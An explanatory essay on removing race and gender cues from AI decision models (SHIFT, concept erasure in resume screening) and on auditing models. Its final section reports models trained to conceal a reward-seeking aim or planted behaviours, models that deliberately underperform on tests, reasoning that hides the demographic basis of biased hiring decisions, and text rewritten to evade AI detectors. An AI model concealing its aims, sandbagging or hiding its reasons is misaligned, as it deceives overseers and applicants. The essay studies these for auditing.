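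NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. The Earnest case shows how a state might proceed. Massachusetts argued that using the college default rate violated the federal credit law and was unfair under the state's own consumer protection act. The federal claim would now be harder to make, but the CFPB cannot amend the state act.

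## Deleting the learned features that people judge irrelevant

A lender that no longer wants to score applicants by their college's default rate can delete that column from its data. A language model that reads biographies has no gender column to delete, but it can still infer gender from pronouns, first names and many other details. Anyone who wants to remove that information first has to find it among the numbers the model computes internally.

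In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features inside a classifier one at a time and switches off those they judge irrelevant to the task. SHIFT depends on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into features that a person might be able to read.

### Sparse autoencoders

For each word or word fragment in a text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small model, the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) tests a possible explanation, that the model represents more features, such as "female" or "hospital",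 than there are numbers in the list. Under this explanation, each feature is a direction, a particular pattern across all 512 numbers. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little as long as only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. It converts an activation **x** into a much longer list of feature strengths *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions **f**₁, **f**₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

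‖**x** − (*c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + …)‖² + α(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + …)

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation, and the second is a penalty for every feature in use, equal to α times the feature's strength. Suppose that switching on one more feature at a strength of 0.5 would cut the squared error from 0.30 to 0.10. If α is 0.1, the feature adds a penalty of 0.05, which is less than the 0.20 reduction in error, so using it lowers the total. With α at 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 and using the feature raises the total. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation.

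The autoencoder learns its features without labels. A person can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 do this. It wrote a description from sample passages, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would activate on others. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features on one layer's list scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 and, weakly, to people's names. These scores are modest, but in the early layers the features were still much easier to describe than the model's raw numbers.

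### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, but the training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the right answer perfectly, and nothing in the data indicated that the classifier should use profession instead. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

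Most methods for removing an unwanted cue need some training examples in which the cue predicts the wrong answer, but SHIFT does not. Marks and colleagues argue that a cue like gender is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. In SHIFT, a person judges whether each feature is relevant to the purpose of the decision.

They began by finding the features that the classifier relied on. They had trained autoencoders for several points in every layer, and for each feature they estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set the feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would have taken too long, so they used an approximation based on gradients, which measure how quickly the error changes as a feature gets stronger or weaker. They selected the 67 features whose estimated effects were large enough.

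The researchers then inspected all 67 features, looking at the passages that activated each one most strongly and the words that the language model became more or less likely to predict without it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They ablated all 55 by setting them to zero whenever the classifier ran. As an optional last step, they retrained the edited classifier on the same biased data.

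The table gives the results on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means no connection. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
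| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated using the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also show how accurate the classifier was for people who fit the stereotype and people who did not. The original correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to about 93% and 85%, and retraining brought them to 95% and 91%. It is surprising that retraining helped, since gender still predicted profession in the data. Presumably, profession was the easier signal to use once the 55 features were gone.

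The concept bottleneck is closer to an allowed list, because its classifier sees only how closely a biography matches a set of chosen concepts. It removed much of the reliance on gender, but less than SHIFT did. For the two rows that used the balanced set, the researchers chose what to ablate by measuring its effect on gender accuracy on that set, which SHIFT did not use. SHIFT relied on human judgment instead and did as well on average, and better for the worst group.

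The poor result for neurons, the individual units of the network, may be partly due to how they were measured. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had measured neurons at an unhelpful point in the network. By measuring them one step earlier and estimating their effects with a better method, they could explain a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. But they tested this only on matching verbs to their subjects, and SHIFT also needs units that a person can interpret. Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

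A bigger reservation is that the people judging the features had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the unwanted cue. Someone looking for gender will recognise a feature that responds to "she", but it is harder to know whether they would notice a cue they had not thought of. Researchers have approached that question through blind audits of models with planted flaws.

### Repeating the test without a person

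Reading features is slow, so later researchers automated SHIFT. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge which features were irrelevant. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, and the paper recommends a faster version without the judge. SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks, includes a test of this kind. It trains a small classifier to predict gender, finds the features that matter most to the classifier, and ablates them. Because somebody has already named gender as the problem and supplied the labels, the test measures how well an autoencoder isolates gender and no longer tests anyone's judgment of relevance.

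Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test to see whether several autoencoders work better than one. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy on profession that the ablation achieves:

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

By this formula, SHIFT scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining. Gadgil and colleagues' scores were far lower. For professors and nurses, their best method, boosting, scored 0.066. Boosting trains eight autoencoders in sequence, each on whatever the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. A single large autoencoder with the same total number of features scored 0.047. Boosting also scored highest for the three other pairs of professions, but in each case its confidence interval overlapped with the large autoencoder's.

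The difference from SHIFT is probably largely due to the set-up. Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 features at one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues ablated 55 from throughout the model. If a classifier can get information about gender from several places, removing it from one may have little effect.

The test is also suspect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at the usual setting, two of four autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. On artificial data, where the true features are known, the test gave better scores to worse autoencoders when many features were ablated. Chanin concludes that nobody should use the test to compare autoencoders. This casts more doubt on the ranking of boosting over its rivals than on SHIFT, because Marks and colleagues assessed SHIFT by accuracy on each group. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit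 Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, later matched SHIFT's performance on the biographies with a method that needs less computation and finds the important features by regression.

### A detector that uses only features with tested descriptions

SHIFT works like a banned list, because any feature that nobody deletes stays in use. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to an allowed list. Its detector classifies a text as written by a person or an AI, and it can use a feature only if the feature's written description has passed a test.

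For each feature, Google's Gemini model reads ten documents and writes a description of at most 20 words. It then sorts 50 documents into bands by how strongly it predicts the feature will respond. The feature's score, *s*, is the rank correlation between the predicted bands and the true ones. The detector keeps the feature if *s* is at least 0.7 and sets it to zero otherwise. It then computes a weighted sum of the remaining features, so an auditor can list the ones that contributed most to any decision.

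Dugan and colleagues tried the rule on three sets of features, all from Google's Gemma 2 2B model. The ready-made set came from existing autoencoders. For the adapted set, they trained those autoencoders further on texts from the detection task. For the third set, they trained Gemma itself to detect AI text, then adapted the autoencoders to it. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts that each version caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written ones. COLING and RAID are collections of human and AI text, and only the first column's texts resemble the training data.

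| Features used | COLING, familiar | COLING, unfamiliar | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made, all | 84.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Ready-made, only those that pass | 75.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| Adapted, all | 86.8 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Adapted, only those that pass | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| From the trained detector, all | 98.1 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| From the trained detector, only those that pass | 96.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |

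With the ready-made features, the restriction reduced detection of the unfamiliar COLING texts by 20 percentage points. With the adapted features, it reduced detection by about five points on familiar text and almost not at all elsewhere. An ordinary detector, with no autoencoder and no readable features, caught 98.9% of the familiar texts but only 53.2% of the unfamiliar COLING ones. Limiting a model to features with tested descriptions therefore need not make it much less accurate, at least when the autoencoders have been trained on the right kind of text.

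The rule selects features that people can understand, but those features aren't necessarily relevant. In a version trained to spot peer reviews written by GPT-4o, one of the most influential features was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 AI-written reviews and 11 human ones. Relying on this feature could count against a human reviewer who uses double colons. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk may be fair evidence if AI text shows it consistently across contexts, and they leave the choice to whoever audits the detector. That seems reasonable for software used only to identify the author, but it would be harder to defend if the same score decided whether a journal took a review seriously.

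### Whether the descriptions are right

People judge a feature's relevance from a description or a few sample passages, so a misleading description can lead to a wrong decision. Dugan and colleagues tested their descriptions by having Gemini rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. If the descriptions are accurate, removing a feature that matters more to the detector should change its output more. The correlation between a feature's importance and the change in output was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied COLING texts.

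In another test, Gemini rewrote AI-written documents to make them look human. When given only a plain request to do so, it fooled the detectors at most 8.7% of the time. When it also got the list of active features and could revise three times, it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. The feature descriptions evidently contain a good deal of information about what the detectors use.

But many of the descriptions are too broad. Dugan and colleagues informally checked a sample by turning each description into an exact search pattern and comparing the matches with the feature's actual behaviour. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest covered cases in which the feature did not respond. Their example is a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score.

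This kind of mistake could easily make a relevance check fail. Suppose a feature responds to hospital work only when the text is about a woman. If most of the sample passages about hospital work are about women, the feature's description might be "hospital duties". A person would then keep the feature as relevant to nursing, and the classifier would still use gender.

A good description also doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will have the intended effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders and compared how well language models could describe their features with how well the features worked for steering. Steering here means strengthening a feature to change what a model writes. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the one with the better descriptions is also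 better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at the features with the strongest effects. This evidence is indirect because SHIFT weakens features instead of strengthening them, but it is a reason to measure what a deletion does and not rely on the feature's description.

### Whether the list is complete

Autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly. Those in the SHIFT experiment missed between 1% and 15% of the variation, and nobody can read or judge the part they missed, which could still contain information about gender. The low gender accuracy after retraining suggests that little remained in this case, because any remaining gender information would have helped the classifier fit the biased data.

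A second problem is that another autoencoder might have produced a different list of features. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and matched up their features. They counted a matched pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had excellent descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who works through every feature from one autoencoder may therefore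 miss readable features that another would have found.

Several researchers have replied that the instability depends on how people train the autoencoders. *Position* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched features of TopK autoencoders with a suitable design, though a high average similarity is easier to reach than a high share of close matches. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves consistency by tying the direction that detects each feature to the direction that rebuilds it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M with three different seeds. When the autoencoder kept 64 features at a time, 64% of its features reappeared with both other seeds. The share was 56% at 128 features and 3% at 256, where the drop was partly because most features had stopped responding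 to anything. They also predicted fairly well from a single run which features would reappear, so an auditor could flag the doubtful ones without training more autoencoders.

Training on more data helps too, but the usual measures of quality don't show when an autoencoder has been trained on enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched that autoencoder's features, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

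Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that many features are unstable but argue that those features matter less. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Deleting stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were rarer and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. As a group, they also covered much the same region of the activations in every run, although the autoencoders divided that region into features differently.

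If that is right, a person who deletes every feature related to gender will remove roughly the same information whichever set of learned features they use. However, they may decide to keep a feature that mixes gender with something relevant. Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of importance also averages over ordinary text, so it can understate features that matter only in rare cases. A feature that responds to "née" would hardly affect a model's predictions overall, but it could reveal the gender of the few people whose biographies include the word.

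### When one concept is spread over many features

SHIFT had to delete 55 features to remove what was essentially one cue. Gadgil and colleagues had a related problem when they combined eight autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. The combination scored 0.021 for professors and nurses, worse than the single large autoencoder. They suggest that it held so many near-copies of the gender features that ablating 20 features left many of them in place.

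More specific features can also encode a general concept. Paulo and Belrose describe how a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion", because a separate feature for "lion" already covers it. Similarly, a feature for women might not activate on "actress" if that word has its own feature. Deleting the general feature would then leave the specific one, which would still indicate gender.

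*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no autoencoder can reliably separate two features that always occur together in its training data. SHIFT avoids this problem by training its autoencoders on general text, which includes male nurses and female professors, rather than on the biased biographies. This would not help with a cue that accompanies the right answer almost everywhere. Another approach is to remove a single direction that represents gender or race, without using feature descriptions, but then someone has to name the cue in advance.

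Marks and colleagues could measure how much gender information remained because their balanced set had gender labels. An employer that used SHIFT on its own hiring model might not have such a set. It could run paired tests instead, but only on cues it had thought of, such as names and pronouns. It would have to rely on whoever read the features to recognise any other cue.

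## Removing race and gender from a language model's internal representations

An employer that knows which attributes it wants to ban can look for the pattern that represents each one in a model's activations and neutralise it, without needing a person to read through the model's features. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender in models that screen resumes. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, simpler tests but failed once the prompts described a real employer.

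### How realistic details brought the bias back

Karvonen and Marks ran paired tests on 111 real resumes from IT workers, varying the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on fairness. With no other context, four open models recommended interviews for Black and White applicants at rates that differed on average by two percentage points or less.

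The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B chose Black candidates 11.6 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same resumes. The gap for Gemma-3 12B was 10.3 points, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points. Any bias that the realistic details produced favoured Black and female candidates. The bias persisted when the researchers deleted the diversity-related language from Meta's text, so it cannot be due to that language alone.

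These figures are averages over the four instructions, and no wording was reliably the best. The instruction that held Mistral's gap to 4.1 points left Gemini's at 10.8.

Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before answering reduced the racial gap. Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as not measurable, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by nearly four points on average. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of about five to eight points returned.

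In another test, they anonymised the resumes and added one line listing membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The four open models favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants by 2.3 to 7.6 points, so deleting names, which removed the gap in the study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, would not be enough here.

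### Written reasoning that omits the bias

An employer may not be able to catch this by reading the reasons a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks searched these reasons for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o review them. They found none, even when the decisions were clearly biased. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which is trained to reason, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the applicant's demographics on 63 resumes, but it did not cite demographics in any of those cases.

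One of the 63 resumes described about 20 years of IT work in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it cited the lack of experience at a modern technology company and recommended rejection. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, and an employer would normally see only one of them.

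The problem also occurs outside hiring. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a coherent argument each time.

Some models mention race and gender more often than others. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same resumes. They called a bias unstated if the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. By that standard, five models had an unstated bias towards women and five had one towards applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly of three to five points. But Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed demographics openly, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

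Even when a model mentions a person's background, the mention may not show whether it affected the decision. On loan applications, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant, which Arcuschin and colleagues counted as disclosure whether or not the description was true. Reasoning can also reduce a bias without revealing what remains. In tests of stereotyped word associations, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning greatly reduced bias in GPT and Claude models but changed it little in Gemini and Llama.

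### Moving every activation to the midpoint

Concept erasure is the general name for removing information about an attribute from a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks used a version called affine concept editing, which sets the attribute to a neutral value. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
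2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely for other reasons count for less, then rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, **u**.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along **u** (its projection), and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real application, shift each activation **v** along **u** until its projection equals *b*:

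**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Suppose the two group averages project to 2 and −1 on **u**, so their midpoint is 0.5. An activation that projects to 3 moves down by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, to 0.5. An activation that projects to −4 also moves to 0.5, so later layers receive the same value along **u** for both. The parts of each activation at right angles to **u** do not change.

The researchers did the same for gender and applied both shifts at every layer and to every word or word fragment. A simpler method sets the projection to zero. In the example, zero is closer to the group at −1 than to the group at 2, so it is not neutral. Zeroing worked on two of the models in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

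### Results on four models

The table shows the racial gap in interview rates before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates, or candidates from the historically Black colleges. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, used here to check whether the edit damaged the model's general ability.

| Model | Names, Meta details | Colleges, Meta details | Names, General Motors details, top 10% only | Change in MMLU score |
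|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | −0.1 |

The remaining gap was usually below one point. The largest was for gender, where Mistral's preference for women fell from 6.8 points to 2.4 with Meta's details. Karvonen and Marks report that bias was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages across four instructions, and an employer would use just one. Under one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before the edit. Under another, it favoured men by 3.2 points. The 5.4-point gap is a difference of 12 applications, with 222 for each sex, so some of it may be chance.

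The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain this one, because acceptance rose for both groups, from about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates to 67% of each. Mistral's acceptance rates fell, from 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates to about 33% of each. The edit equalised the groups' rates but did not control the overall rate, so an employer would have to check that separately.

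An employer also needs access to a model's activations to edit them. Karvonen and Marks had this access only for the open models, and a company that rents a commercial model from its developer usually doesn't have it.

### Information that survives the edit

A model may still encode race even when interview rates are similar. *LEACE* (2023) presents an erasure method with a firmer guarantee. It makes the two groups' average activations identical on the data used to fit it, so a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, can predict race no better with the activations than without them.

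Karvonen and Marks's edit does not guarantee this, because dividing by the standard deviations tilts **u** away from the actual difference between the averages. Suppose the groups differ by 6 on one number whose standard deviation is 12, and by 3 on another whose standard deviation is 1. After scaling, the differences are 0.5 and 3, so **u** points almost entirely along the second number. Shifting along **u** leaves a difference of about 5.4 on the first. A classifier could still make some use of that difference, though the first number is noisy.

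Even a perfect linear erasure can leave non-linear traces. Suppose two of the remaining numbers are each either 1 or −1 and average zero in both groups, but always match for one group and always differ for the other. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups, but their product is always 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Language models can compute such combinations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that non-linear classifiers can still recover an attribute after linear erasure. Methods that target non-linear traces can leave less room for other information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the attribute became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation.

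Information left after erasure may matter in practice. *LEACE* tests a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Before erasure, the gender gap in how reliably the classifier recognised members of a profession had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in that profession. After erasure, the correlation was 0.39.

Karvonen and Marks were trying to equalise decisions, not to erase every trace of race, and they tested only the decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, also measured internal representations. They adapted the same hiring task for three smaller, unedited models and found a direction in the models' activations that represents a person's expertise. Strengthening it raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and reversing it lowered the rate to 25%. Demographic cues shifted activations along this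 direction, even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. A different prompt might turn that internal difference into a biased decision, although Fuentes and Mueller did not show this. The link between expertise and hiring was also weak in Llama-3 8B, where rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

### Whether the edit works in new settings

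Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success transferring an edit from one task to another. They worked with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications. The direction of bias also differed, with Gemma favouring White and Asian applicants.

For each task, they searched for a set of directions that together encode race. They tested a set by copying the values along its directions from one applicant to another and checking whether the decision changed as it would if the names were swapped. In Gemma, the best set passed about 85% of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average across applicants, which reduced the gaps between races by 57% for university admissions and 38% for hiring.

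Editing the directions found for admissions also reduced the hiring gaps, by 63% in a separate test. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same university applications as a bulleted list, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. When the applications stated race outright, the edit reduced the gaps, but so did overwriting the whole activation with an average. The reduction may therefore not have come from changing the race directions specifically. The edits transferred even less well in Llama.

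Karvonen and Marks's edit passed a harder test, because it had to carry over from invented scenarios to real resumes and from names to colleges. They used larger models, derived their directions from many kinds of decisions, and edited every layer instead of one. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and no experiment has separated their effects.

Newer models may not need the edit, but the evidence for this is weak. Gao and colleagues found no racial or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, but their prompts gave little more than the firm, job title and location. The models in the 2025 experiments had also passed tests with similarly sparse prompts before the extra details made them biased. Arcuschin and colleagues found bias in the same direction in several other models but did not try to remove it. As of early December 2026, no published study appears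 to have repeated the edit on newer models.

### Whether erasing race also erases relevant evidence

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that earlier research suggests linear erasure removes some information a model needs for its task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that erasing an attribute unavoidably conflicts with keeping that information when the attribute is correlated with what the model should predict.

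Suppose a job requires an engineering degree, which 60% of the male applicants and 30% of the female applicants have. A score of 1 for applicants with the degree and 0 for everyone else averages 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. After a perfect linear erasure of gender, every linear score must have the same average for men and women. The score could ignore the degree, which would make it useless, or it could add 0.3 for every woman. A woman with the degree would then score 1.3 and a man with the degree would score 1, so the score would reveal gender among equally qualified applicants, where an employer most wants it hidden.

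He and colleagues demonstrated the problem on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A modified method that erases the difference within each diagnosis separately recovered most of the accuracy LEACE had lost.

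A hiring version of that method would need examples labelled by whether each person could do the job, and employers already have to collect such examples when they validate a test. Karvonen and Marks may have avoided much of the problem by computing their directions from scenarios that vary the person's demographics and keep the other facts the same. Race should correlate little with qualifications in such data, so the difference between the averages should contain little information about qualifications.

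But they did not measure whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates. The MMLU scores suggest little loss of general knowledge in two of the models, which is only indirect evidence about hiring. In the college test, the edit should remove what Morehouse indicates about race and keep what it indicates about education. The smaller gap does not show whether the edit did both, because the researchers picked colleges of similar standing.

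### A ban without a list of what is relevant

The experiments set no standard for which features were relevant to the job. The prompts asked for "mid-level information technology roles" without giving detailed requirements, a limitation that Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. An edited model could still reject someone for an old-fashioned resume format, which Claude raised as a concern about both Williams and Baker. It could also prefer resumes written by AI. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only for bias between Black and White candidates and between male and female candidates, not for bias involving age, disability or other ethnic groups.

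Arcuschin and colleagues' method could help to extend the ban to other attributes. They had one language model read a sample of applications and propose attributes that might affect decisions, then rewrite applications to add or remove each attribute. They found that QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a software job whose description mentioned no languages, and that two Gemma models favoured formal writing on loan applications. If a developer decides that such an attribute is irrelevant to the task, they could try to find its direction and neutralise it. The method would still miss any attribute that the first model did not propose.

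## Blind audits of models with planted goals and features

Karvonen and Marks knew they were looking for race and gender. To test how well audits work without that kind of knowledge, researchers plant a goal or feature in a model and give the model to auditors without telling them what was planted. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often the auditors find it.

### The hidden-objectives audit

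In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automated system that grades a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of four human teams found the aim without being told what it was.

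Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that teams identified the aim by inspecting which features were active. The 2025 study also had the model write the user's next message and continue raw text, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. Either technique may bring out information the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

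Four teams are too few to show how often audits succeed, and a team cannot repeat an audit once it has learned the answer. Success also depends on what the auditors are looking for. In another 2025 study, auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Success rates across 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using two methods separately, which made 56 models.

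The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
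| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools came with a helper model that generated varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but having the model continue raw text raised them to 15 in 16.

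A model's training affected the agent's success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

The scoring behind these rates is lenient, because the agent succeeds even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

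### Finding which inputs a model uses

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to checking a list of permitted features. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a random rule that used one to four of the fields. An AI auditor saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to work out the rule.

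The study scored the auditor's list of fields with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct fields named / (fields named + fields in the rule)

If a rule uses four fields and an auditor names three, two of them correct, the auditor scores 4/7, or 57%. The table gives average scores for models not trained to explain themselves. Relevance patching traces the output back through the network to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision.

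| Fields in the rule | Decisions only | With relevance patching | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 90.2% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 67.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 56.7% | 38.0% |

Relevance patching clearly helps, but its 57% score on four-field rules is no better than the 8/14 an auditor would get by listing all ten fields. Most hiring and lending models use far more than four inputs.

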